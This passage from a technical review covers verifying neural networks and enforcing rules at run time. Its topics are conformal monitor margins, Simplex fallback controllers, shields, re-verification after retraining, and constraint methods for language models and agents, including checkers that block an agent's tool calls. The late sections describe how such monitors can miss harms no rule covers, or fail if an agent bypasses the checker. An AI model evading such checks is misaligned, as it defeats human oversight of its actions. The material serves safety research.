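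To correct for the change in conditions, they choose a larger margin from the same records. They measure the change by the *total variation distance* ε, the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. A change of ε can lower the coverage by at most ε, so the margin has to cover a share of about 1 − δ + ε of the old errors. In the example, ε was 0.142 and there were 2,000 calibration runs, so the margin moved from the 1,601st smallest error to about the 1,885th, and coverage reached the target again.

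No finite margin works once the change, ε, is as large as the permitted failure rate, δ, so a monitor with a permitted failure rate of 5% can tolerate only a change of less than 5%. The engineer also has to know ε in advance. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from hundreds of runs under the new conditions, but an engineer may not have those runs before deployment.

### The logical loss as a confidence score

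Flinkow and colleagues also suggested using the constraints for confidence scores. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, predictions with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. A logical loss does not give a calibrated score by itself. Different logics can give different values for the same advice, and these can't all be the probability that the advice is right. At 0.8 km, the unsafe advice has a truth value of 0.86 in Gödel logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic. Converting losses with e^(−loss) gives 0.61 for QLL with p = 5 and 0.47 for DL2.

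A perfect score would not mean much either, because the 1 km rule doesn't apply at 5 km, so any advice given there satisfies it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore proposes reporting its Rule Violation Score, which measures compliance, alongside accuracy.

What a violation can provide is a lower limit on the error. If the correct output always satisfies the rule, the network's output is at least as far from the correct output as it is from the nearest allowed one. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) describes a score based on a violation. The network predicts a vector as a size R and a direction d. A correct direction has length 1, but nothing forces the network's direction to have that length, so the score is

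> u = R · |length of d − 1|

If the length of d isn't 1, then d is wrong by at least the difference between its length and 1. The prediction may still be right, because an error in R can cancel the error in d. For example, if R is 2 and d has length 0.5, the score is 1, but their product may be exactly the correct vector. A large score therefore suggests that the prediction is wrong but doesn't prove it. A score of zero doesn't prove that the prediction is right, because a vector of length 1 can point the wrong way. The score also has to be computed from the raw output, since a hard-constraint layer would always make it zero.

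To estimate the probability that a violation signals an error, we need records of how often such violations coincided with errors. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) describes *error detection rules* that use such records. For example, if a car classifier reports both "toyota" and "us", one rule could delete one of the labels and a second rule could replace it. A program selects the detection rules by how well they identify real errors in the data. This makes the rules useful as warnings, but their reliability, like that of conformal margins, depends on the data staying the same. No experiment seems to have tested whether the DL2 or QLL loss, calibrated in this way, predicts errors better than the network's own probabilities.

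*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a related score, which measures whether a prediction survives six mild changes to the image, such as blur and a slight rotation. On clean images, the score added no information about whether the prediction was right beyond the network's ordinary confidence. It did help on adversarial images, where an attacker had corrupted that confidence.

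### Falling back to a simpler controller

If the monitor rejects an output, the system needs a fallback. The *Simplex architecture* pairs the learned controller with a simpler, safer one, and a monitor switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases run-time safety on this arrangement. The backup controller doesn't have to perform the whole task, but it must have been verified to keep the system safe.

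The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed, so it can't wait until a rule such as "do not hit the obstacle" is broken. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle and the backup brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs 40 metres to stop. If checking and switching take 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 4 metres before it starts braking. If the distance reading may also be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor must switch by the time the reading falls to 46 metres.

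Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built systems that switch from a neural network to a backup controller, one for a balancing pendulum and one for a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated the states from which the backup always recovers, and switched to it when the pendulum was about to leave that region. For the rover, whose behaviour is harder to describe with equations, they set limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles. They report that the backup prevented faults caused by the networks.

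Graphics processors run networks quickly on average, but with unpredictable delays, and a late command can destabilise a pendulum. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the monitor and the backup in a separate, isolated part of the same chip, where a delay or a cyberattack on the network's side could not stop them. The system can also become unstable if the two controllers keep taking over from each other. A common remedy is to return control to the network only when the system is well inside the safe region.

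Some systems, such as aircraft, have no simple backup because they can't stop and wait. For ACAS Xu, the obvious backup is the original lookup table, but the networks were meant to replace that table because of its size.

### Blocking actions in advance

A *shield* leaves the learned controller running but blocks its dangerous actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a rule that lists the allowed actions for each state. If the controller chooses an allowed action, the shield doesn't change it. Otherwise the system takes an action from the list, such as the one the controller rates highest.

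Building the list requires looking more than one step ahead. At 46 metres, accelerating breaks no rule immediately, but it leads to a state where the car can no longer stop, so the shield blocks it. Given a list of possible actions and a certificate B, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to another acceptable state. If B is correct, at least one such action always remains, as the earlier "for every state, some action" formula requires.

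Where chance plays a part, the shield limits the risk instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a small simulated world where an agent must reach a goal along a slippery cliff without falling into lava. Before training, a program calculated the risk of every action in every state. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent learned to earn high rewards early and broke the safety rule only a few times. Without a shield, it also learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training.

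These calculations need a model of how the world responds. The model can be exact for a grid with known rules, but someone has to estimate it for a real road, and a shield built on a wrong model may allow a dangerous action. A certificate can also be a neural network that nobody has verified. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) criticises earlier work on shields for using such certificates and proposes verifying them while the system runs.

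### Repairing an output with gradient steps

The logical loss can also correct an output if a program applies gradient descent to the output instead of the weights. For the encounter at 0.8 km, the two steps calculated earlier on DL2's loss would raise "left" above "clear", and the system would advise a left turn. A layer can make this correction exactly in one step, so gradient steps are more useful for outputs such as a whole path, where no simple formula gives the nearest allowed output.

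In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) checked and corrected the actions of a simulated robot arm while its controller was running. The arm had to put a can in a box without tilting the can by more than 5 degrees. The controller was a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts with random actions and removes the noise step by step. At each step, a second network predicted where the actions would move the can. The program scored this path with Signal Temporal Logic and shifted the actions in the direction that improved the score.

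| Method | Runs that broke the tilt rule | Average tilt | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 84% | 8.5° | 100% |
| Generate several action sequences, keep the best | 82% | 8.4° | 98% |
| Gradient steps | 4% | 1.9° | 100% |

Choosing among finished sequences hardly helped, probably because few of them kept the can upright. The result for gradient steps is impressive, but it comes from one task with 50 runs per method. If the true violation rate were 10%, 50 runs would still produce two or fewer violations about one time in nine.

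Other formulas are harder to satisfy. *STLCG++* (2025) reports that with similar guidance, only 52% of the generated paths satisfied one formula about visiting and staying in certain regions, and 63% satisfied another. It also notes that guidance does not guarantee satisfaction. As in training, gradient descent can stop before the formula is true, and smooth connectives can give a false formula a value with the same sign as a true one.

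A final check with the exact formula solves part of this problem. The program can discard a path that fails and generate another, though each new attempt takes time. If each attempt succeeded independently 52% of the time, ten attempts would all fail only about once in 1,500 cases, and the system could then use its backup. But the check covers only the predicted path, so if the second network wrongly predicts that the can stays upright, the program will accept a path that tips it over. A conformal margin for the prediction error would help, with the limits described above.

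### Does a run-time check make verification unnecessary?

The case for relying on monitors is that they work where verifiers fail, because a monitor can check the output of a network of any size and only has to handle inputs that actually occur. Nesti and colleagues treat every network as untrustworthy and don't try to verify it.

However, this approach moves the verification from the network to the backup and the monitor. In the braking example, someone has to prove that the backup stops the car within 40 metres and that the monitor switches to it in time. These proofs are easier than one about a large network, which is the main advantage of the approach, but the system's safety depends on both.

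When violations are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If one run in 10,000 would end in a violation and the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of safe runs, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm makes a car brake hard, the monitor may cause accidents, and drivers may turn it off. Even a harmless fallback can stop the system from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most run-time checks assess local safety, but a locally safe command can still make it impossible to complete a journey. Property-driven training remains worthwhile with a monitor in place, because a network that seldom breaks its rules needs the fallback less often.

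A wrong sensor reading can make both the network and the monitor fail. If an intruder is 0.8 km away but the sensor reports 1.3 km, the 1 km rule appears not to apply, and the monitor accepts "clear". *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components often share faults, so adding a second one may not catch the error. A different kind of sensor is a better check. If the error has a known limit, the monitor can also raise the rule's threshold by that amount. For example, if readings are never wrong by more than 0.1 km, it would forbid "clear" for any reading below 1.1 km.

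Whether a monitor can replace a proof about the network therefore depends on the rule. If the distance reading is correct, a monitor can guarantee that the system never advises "clear" within 1 km, because it can always choose the better turn instead. It can't guarantee that the aircraft stay apart, because once they are too close, it may be too late for any advice to help. Guaranteeing that they stay apart requires a proof about what happens after each piece of advice. That proof will rest on assumptions, such as the intruder's top speed, and a monitor can check during the flight whether they still hold.

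## Do verified properties survive further training?

A verifier's proof covers one network with one set of weights. A single step of gradient descent changes nearly all the weights, so the proof no longer applies after any update, although the property may still be true. This matters for systems that adapt after deployment. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) considers self-driving cars, whose developers collect unusual scenes from the road and fine-tune the network on them. A similar problem arises with medical devices. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) notes that US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow pre-planned model updates only if someone can show beforehand that they are safe.

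How often a property is lost depends on the new data. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, proved ACAS Xu's Property 3 for 42 networks, retrained them on other encounters, and could still prove it for 37. They also taught two image classifiers five new classes each, using only images of the new classes, and none of the 50 robustness proofs still held. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.8% on five digits to 46.9% on all ten, roughly what it would score if it recognised only the new ones, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. All ten fairness proofs still held for an income classifier retrained on data similar to the old.

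### What to require of a system that keeps learning

Flinkow and colleagues point to Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann's *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns* (2023) when they note that specifications are scarce, especially for systems that continue to learn. For the collision-avoidance network, the requirements might include:

- A rule on the output: every version of the network satisfies the 1 km rule.
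- A limit on change: within 1 km, an update moves no score by more than 0.15.
- A rule on the learning process: no update takes effect until a verifier has proved the 1 km rule for the new weights.

The first two are formulas about networks. The limit on change involves an old and a new network, which Roy and colleagues' query language can describe together. The rule on the learning process is about events outside the network, so a differentiable logic can't turn it into a loss, but ordinary software can enforce it. Under this rule, the system never improves if the verifier keeps running out of time.

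A limit on change can also prevent an update from fixing the network's mistakes. If the old network gave bad advice in some encounters, its scores there should change a lot. The limit should therefore cover only the regions where engineers want to keep the old behaviour.

### How much change a margin can absorb

Suppose a verifier has proved something stronger than the 1 km rule, namely that the better turn beats "clear" by at least 0.4:

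> ∀x. distance(x) < 1 km → (left(x) ≥ clear(x) + 0.4 ∨ right(x) ≥ clear(x) + 0.4)

Suppose a second proof shows that an update changes each score by at most 0.15 anywhere in this region. In the worst case, the better turn loses 0.15 and "clear" gains 0.15, so the margin shrinks by 0.30 and is still at least 0.1. So the rule still holds for the new network and doesn't need to be proved again. In general, a rule proved with a margin of m still holds after any update that changes each score by at most m/2.

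The same bound on the change preserves every other rule that had a large enough margin in that region. But each update reduces the guaranteed margin. After the first, only a margin of 0.1 is guaranteed, so the next may move each score by at most 0.05. Engineers can avoid some of this loss by comparing each new version with the original network rather than with the previous version, because later changes may partly cancel earlier ones.

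Bounding each score separately can rule out updates that don't change the advice. For example, raising all three scores by 0.5 leaves the advice the same, but 0.5 is far more than the margin allows. It is better to bound the changes in "left minus clear" and "right minus clear", since each difference may fall by the full 0.4.

### Bounding the change between two networks

As with two runs of one network, bounding the old and new networks separately gives a loose bound on how much the output can change. If a neuron's input runs from 0 to 10 and an update changes its weight from 2.00 to 2.01, the separate ranges allow its output to change by up to 20.1, but the true change is at most 0.1.

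*Differential verification* finds the smaller number by tracking the change itself, as relational verifiers do. Here the weights and biases differ too, so for a linear layer with weights W and biases b,

> change after the layer = W_new · (change before it) + (W_new − W_old) · (old values) + (b_new − b_old)

Both networks receive the same x, so the change is zero at the input, and a ReLU can't increase it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates that the bound stays at exactly zero for two identical copies of a network.

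The bound can still be too loose in a deep network. Suppose a change of 0.01 enters the second layer, and the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 3. In the worst case the change triples at every layer, so after five layers the bound is 2.43, far above the 0.2 per score that a margin of 0.4 allows. The real change may be much smaller, because positive and negative weights partly cancel. Splitting the region tightens the bound but takes time. If the real change is large, a tighter bound won't help, and the engineer has to verify the new network directly. The rule may well still hold, since scores can also move in the safe direction.

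*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that works this way. For proofs that two networks' outputs differ by at most a given amount, its median speed-up over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN.

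The method did not help, however, to prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. The margin argument explains why. Near a border between classes, the old network's best score barely beats the next one, so almost any change could reverse them. As in confidence-based robustness, Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same class only where the old network is confident. If it gives a class a probability of at least δ, that class's score leads every other score by at least

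> ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At 90% confidence, the top score leads by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the class stays the same if no score moves by more than about 1.1. With this weaker requirement, VeryDiff proved more than four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN. The proof shows that confident predictions stay the same, including wrong ones.

### Reusing parts of the earlier proof

For a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, the simplest option is to verify it again after further training. Reusing the earlier proof matters more when a proof takes hours or updates are frequent.

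Cheng and Yan reuse the ranges that a verifier computes for each layer. Suppose the old proof showed that the first layer's outputs lie between 0 and 3, and that the rest of the network turns any values in that range into safe outputs. If both statements are still true with the new weights, the new network is safe. Each statement is easier to check than the whole network, and the checks can run in parallel. The stored ranges are usually wider than the values that occur, so the values can shift slightly after a small update and still fit. If one layer's values leave their range, the program computes a new range and follows it forward until the values fit inside a stored range again. In the worst case they never do, and the whole network needs a new proof.

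Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that steered by camera. They fine-tuned its network four times in a row, and the new checks took between 4.2% and 37.5% of the original verification time. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks. They also froze the convolutional layers, which process the image first, and verified only the layers after them.

Even if the weights stay the same, a proof can also become insufficient when the system meets inputs outside the region the proof covers. In one example, the old proof allowed a neuron values up to 12. When the upper limit on inputs rose from 1 to 1.1, simple interval bounds gave a maximum of 12.4, which seemed to break the proof. An exact calculation over the first two layers gave a maximum of 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applied. On the model car, extending proofs to new inputs took 0.2% to 5.3%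 of the original time.

Another approach reuses the way the old proof divided the problem. A branch-and-bound verifier may spend much of its time choosing which ReLUs to split on. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced IVAN, which starts from the splits that worked for the old network. It must still prove every case for the new weights, so an unhelpful split slows the verifier but can't produce a false proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead saves facts that the verifier has derived and applies them to later queries about the same network, but a weight update could make those facts false.

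Reusing proofs can slow verification down. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied large numbers of robustness queries on fixed networks. An existing method stored ranges from one proof and skipped the remaining layers for any later query whose values fitted inside them. If a network has seven layers and the ranges are stored after the second, a match rate of 80% saves at most 0.8 × 5/7, or 57%, of the work. In their best case, 87% of queries matched and verification was 1.91 times as fast. Where hardly any matched, the extra comparisons made it up to 14% slower. Their own program, FastCert, first tries a sample of 200 queries per image and stores no ranges if the sample suggests that they won't save time. The model car's savings therefore may not carry over to every network.

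### Restricting the weights to a safe region

Engineers can decide in advance how far each weight may move, instead of checking each update afterwards. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a box around the current weights in which every network satisfies the requirement. If the box lets one weight run from 1.9 to 2.1 and a gradient step moves it to 2.15, the program sets it back to 2.1. This is the projection step of PGD, applied to weights instead of inputs. The approach works with any training method and any new data.

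Interval bounds that treat each weight as a range certify the box. For example, a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 and an input of 10 give a product between 19 and 21. These ranges widen from layer to layer, so in a deep network the weights in the early layers may be able to change very little.

The largest box is also not always the most useful, because it may give the most freedom to weights that the next task doesn't need. In a test on handwritten digits, a network restricted in this way reached only 20% accuracy on its next task. Using a small sample of the next task's data to choose which weights to leave free raised accuracy to 73%. These experiments required the network to keep a minimum accuracy on earlier data, rather than to satisfy a rule for every input in a region.

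Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the method to a safety rule. An agent crosses a frozen lake, drawn as a small grid, and must never step into a hole. For every square next to a hole, the rule requires the agent's most probable move to be a safe one. To get a usable gradient, they add up the probabilities of the safe moves and require the total to exceed

> M / (1 + M)

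where M is the largest number of safe moves available in any such square. The same idea fits the collision-avoidance rule, which permits two turns and so has a threshold of 2/3. If "left" and "right" together get 70%, one of them has at least 35%, more than the 30% that remains for "clear". The condition is stricter than necessary, since 50% for "left", 5% for "right" and 45% for "clear" also gives safe advice.

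After learning a second lake with the holes in other places, the agents went back to the first:

| Training on the second lake | Safe runs on the first lake | Success on the second lake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 100% |
| With weights kept inside the certified box | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee covers the holes in the first lake but not those in the second. It also requires listing every dangerous square, which is impossible for encounters between aircraft, where distance and speed vary continuously. For aircraft, the bounds would have to cover a box of weights and a box of inputs at once, which would make them even looser.

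### Keeping the rule in the training

The most direct way to preserve a verified property is to continue property-driven training during every update. For a rule like the 1 km rule, this doesn't require the original training data, because the formula describes the region that PGD searches. The updated network still needs to be verified.

The method of Pham and Sun comes close to this. Their verifier produces a certificate that lists a range for every neuron, valid when the input satisfies the precondition. During retraining, they add a few inputs that satisfy the precondition, labelled by the old network, and a penalty whenever such an input pushes a neuron out of its range. This penalty is in effect a logical loss for a formula about hidden values. If the property still fails, a final step adjusts individual biases to restore it. The table shows how many properties they could still prove.

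| Networks | Proved before | Ordinary retraining | With 20% of the old data | With inputs from the rule's region | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 42 |
| Digits | 25 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Incomes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The extra inputs alone preserved all but one property, and the full method needed the final repair step for only one ACAS Xu network. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the penalty itself preserved any properties. The robustness properties were also mild, covering changes of at most 0.01 per pixel for digits and 0.001 for photographs.

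Networks could keep their verified properties and still forget other things they had learned. In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time, and all 25 properties concerned the first pair, 0 and 1. After four updates without old data, every property still held, but the network misclassified every image of the digits 2 to 7. Keeping a fifth of the old data largely solved this for digits. For photographs, the full method with old data kept all 25 properties through four updates but reached only 33.8% accuracy. Using old data alone gave 45.8% accuracy and kept eight of the properties.

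No one has proved that training with a logical loss makes a property more likely to survive later training without that loss. There is some reason to expect it, because the losses of QLL and STL, unlike DL2's, reward a wider margin, which can absorb a larger change in the network's scores. But a network can also widen its margins by scaling up all its scores, and a later update to its weights may then change the scores more too. Whether the property survives depends on the margin relative to that change, and a logical loss does not control how much a later update changes the scores.

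Das and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence that the training method affects how reusable a proof is. Stored ranges generally matched more queries on networks with certified training than on networks with ordinary or PGD training. The study kept each network's weights fixed, however. Pham and Sun changed the weights, but didn't compare networks first trained with a logical loss to networks first trained without one.

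## Can these methods reach language models and AI agents?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one token and adds it to the text. An *agent* is a language model that also writes *tool calls*, which are commands to other software, for example to search the web or make a bank transfer. Some properties people want from these systems are easy to write as formulas, but others have no accepted formula.

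| Requirement | Formal statement | What the statement leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output format | the text belongs to a given grammar | whether the content is right |
| Permitted tool calls | a rule about the calls, their arguments and their order | what the calls do in the world |
| Consistency | the answers to two related questions fit together | whether either answer is true |
| Stability under paraphrase | the same answer for every rewording of a question | a definition of "rewording" |
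| Honesty | none accepted | – |
| Harmlessness | none accepted | – |

Honesty and harm lack a formal specification, as perception does, but they are harder to specify. A formula for honesty would have to refer to what the model believes, because an honest speaker can be wrong, and there is no accepted way to read beliefs from a network's activations. Harm depends on what a reader does with the text. A ban on certain words can be written as an exact formula, but a model can avoid those words and still explain how to make a poison.

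In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. One of Young's reasons is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone does not establish a fundamental limit, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet verifiers still decide thousands of problems about them.

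### How large a transformer can a verifier handle?

Language models use a network design called the transformer. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and the winning verifier still left 77 of the 200 problems about them undecided. A small language model such as Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, about 22,000 times as many. Researchers may have verified somewhat larger transformers outside the competition, but the gap in size is still very wide.

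Language models are hard to verify partly because they are large and partly because the linear bounds on a transformer's multiplications are loose. Researchers are working on tighter bounds, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) is one recent attempt. A language model also takes its own output as input, so a rule about a whole answer concerns hundreds of runs of the network in a row. Trying every input is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

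*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) uses samples to estimate, rather than prove, how often spelling mistakes or small changes to the embedded text alter a model's output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates kinds of transformer to simpler machines that mathematicians understand well. Neither paper proves anything about a deployed language model, so in practice people use logic in training, or around the model while it runs.

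### Training a model to answer consistently

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond when "not" is added to a question. Recent models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, for instance answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Semantic loss, which penalises a low total probability of satisfying a formula, can be applied to this kind of error. Suppose a model gives "the bridge is open" a probability of 0.8 of being true and, in answer to a separate question, gives "the bridge is closed" 0.6. Exactly one of the two should be true. If we treat the answers as independent, the probability of that is

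> 0.8 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.44

and the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. Its gradient lowers "closed" three times as strongly as "open", because the model was surer of "open". If the bridge is in fact closed, training makes the model more consistent and more wrong. Some other source has to supply the facts.

This calculation needs one probability for each statement. In free text, every token depends on the earlier ones, and adding up the probabilities of all the texts that satisfy a formula usually takes far too much computation. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) avoids this sum by sampling one text from the model and computing the formula's probability under a simpler distribution centred on that sample. The method made outputs more accurate and consistent on structured tasks and reduced the toxicity of GPT-2, an early language model, more than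 comparable training methods did.

Yoon and colleagues examined the models' internals before choosing a loss. They found that a model handles "not" by suppressing its original answer, so it fails when the suppression is too weak. Their loss therefore requires a larger shift away from the original answer when the model was more confident in it. This reduced the failures but did some damage to general abilities, though less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

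Like DL2 on an image classifier, all of these losses make violations rarer but don't rule them out. Another option is to impose the relation after training. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) asks the model about both a hypothesis and its negation, then reconciles the two answers. This improved both of the models tested and needed no training. However, it requires extra questions, and, as in the bridge example, two wrong answers can be consistent with each other.

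### Preference training, read as a formula

Developers often adjust a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred one (the winner) to the other (the loser). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns such pairs into a loss, and has dozens of variants. In *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) start from a loss that already works and recover the logical formula it encodes, reversing the usual translation from formula to loss.

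They treat "the model accepts this answer" as a proposition and give it the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Suppose the winner has a probability of 0.2 and the loser 0.4. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, unless one averages over their length.) There are four cases: the model accepts only the winner (0.12), only the loser (0.32), both (0.08) or neither (0.48). Each loss counts some cases as successes and some as failures, and takes −log of the successes' share of their combined probability. It is clearest to compare four of the losses side by side, leaving out an extra term that CPO and ORPO add in practice.

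| Loss | Successes | Failures | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEUnl, a simple baseline | only the winner (0.12) | everything else (0.88) | 2.12 |
| ORPO | only the winner (0.12) | only the loser (0.32) | 1.30 |
| CPO | only the winner, or both (0.20) | only the loser, or both (0.40) | 1.10 |
| unCPO, a new loss | everything except "only the loser" (0.68) | only the loser (0.32) | 0.39 |

The last three share one core formula, "if the model accepts the loser, it accepts the winner", but differ in which cases they ignore. CPO counts the case where the model accepts both the winner and the loser twice, once for the formula and once against it. An ordinary semantic loss cannot do this, so Richardson and colleagues had to extend the logic.

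The ignored cases strongly affect the loss. A model can satisfy unCPO by accepting neither answer, which makes the "if" part false. If both answers have a probability of 0.01, unCPO's loss is only about 0.01, even though the model doesn't prefer the winner. CPO and ORPO ignore the "neither" case, so their loss is still 0.69.

DPO adds a frozen reference copy of the model to CPO, which brings the number of probabilities to four. Richardson and colleagues find that the cases DPO ignores are hard to justify from first principles, even though it works well in practice. They also calculate that four probabilities can define up to 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) losses, many of them useless. In a small trial with a half-billion-parameter model, the best of four new losses beat CPO in 52.0% of comparisons judged by another model. The other three did worse than CPO, including unCPO at 46.0%. The trial shows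 little more than that the method can produce usable losses.

This reading doesn't guarantee anything about the trained model. It also shows that the meaning of "harmless" in preference training comes entirely from the choices of the people who labelled the pairs, since the formula contains only a winner and a loser.

### Removing forbidden tokens

*Constrained decoding* enforces a format while the model writes. Before each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the output must be JSON, a common data format, and the model would open with "Sure" 60% of the time and with a brace 30% of the time, the brace gets all the probability. The output is guaranteed to fit the format, whatever the model's size, provided that at least one valid token is always available and the text doesn't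 hit a length limit before it is complete.

Researchers have disagreed about how much constraining a model's output lowers its quality, because several studies found that models reason worse under a strict format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most of the decline to the prompt and the format, and little to the removal of tokens. They prove that if the right answer satisfies the constraint, and the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, removing tokens can't lower the probability of the right answer.

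Their experiments fit this. One task was to join the last letters of four names. When models reasoned freely and a second model then extracted the answer, requiring exactly four letters raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. When the models had to reason inside JSON, four of the six were 13 to 21 points less accurate than with free reasoning and a constrained answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) recommends switching the constraint on only for the final answer, which gave a valid format every time and used 5 to 20 extra tokens. Switching too early cut the reasoning short and lowered accuracy by over 30% on school mathematics problems.

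The theorem covers less than it seems to. Suppose a booking form accepts only "New Delhi" and "Mumbai". The model starts with "New" 90% of the time, nearly always continuing with "York", and with "Mumbai" the other 10%. After "New", it gives "Delhi" a probability of 1%.

| Answer | No constraint | Constrained decoding | Best use of the model's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
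| New Delhi | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| Mumbai | 10% | 10% | 92% |

"New" is a valid start, so the program lets it through and then forces "Delhi". If Mumbai is right, accuracy is 10% with or without the constraint, as the theorem allows. But the form would have rejected "New York", and someone would have noticed the error. The constraint produces "New Delhi" instead, which the form accepts, so the customer flies to the wrong city. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this result "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as a particular danger for models below 3 billion parameters.

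A semantic probabilistic layer would compute the last column, since it rescales whole answers instead of single tokens. This takes too much computation for long texts. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model beforehand to suit its grammar. Over three tasks and three model sizes, this improved constrained output by 9.8 points on average without slowing generation. Unlike in the Warcraft experiments with CASPER, training for the constraint helped a lot here even with the constraint enforced at the end.

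### Checking an agent's actions before they run

An agent's tool calls are much easier to check than its prose, because they have fixed names and arguments. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger event, a condition and a response. For example, before any transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop, to run a predefined action, or to have the model reconsider.

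One test of safety rules used an agent that gives instructions to a household robot. Without rules, the agent carried out 78.57% of the tasks likely to break something and 28.57% of those likely to start a fire. With rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules took milliseconds.

The zero should be read with caution, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The rule against pouring water on a laptop relies on a list of things that may get wet. A rule for programming agents might look for the command that deletes files, and would miss a program that deletes them another way. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they stopped 87.26% of the risky programs and prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios,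 compared with all eight for the handwritten rules.

Many rules concern the order of actions, such as "no refund without an earlier identity check". An agent's past calls are a finite list, so a program can check exactly whether they follow such a rule. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the agent keeps proposing calls until a solver finds one that complies, and returns an error if it runs out of attempts. *MENTOR* (2026) takes its rules from procedure manuals, blocks calls that break them and advises the model on what to do next.

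Such checks can improve performance, as *MENTOR* did for several agents. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a plausible reason. A forbidden action can silently corrupt the records an agent is working on and make the task impossible to complete, so blocking that action helps with both safety and task success.

These systems guarantee that no call runs if it breaks a written rule, as long as the agent cannot bypass the checker and the conditions are programmed correctly. They don't guard against harms that no rule covers. *MetaAct* (2026) tries to cover more of these harms by generating rules from an agent's own failures and replaying past runs to test them, but it can only express rules that fit a fixed set of types.

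### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want far more than checks on tool calls. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a specification of acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in the world model. For collision avoidance, the world model would describe how aircraft move, and the specification might limit the probability that two of them come within 1 km of each other. People would have to trust these three parts, but not the AI that proposes the actions.

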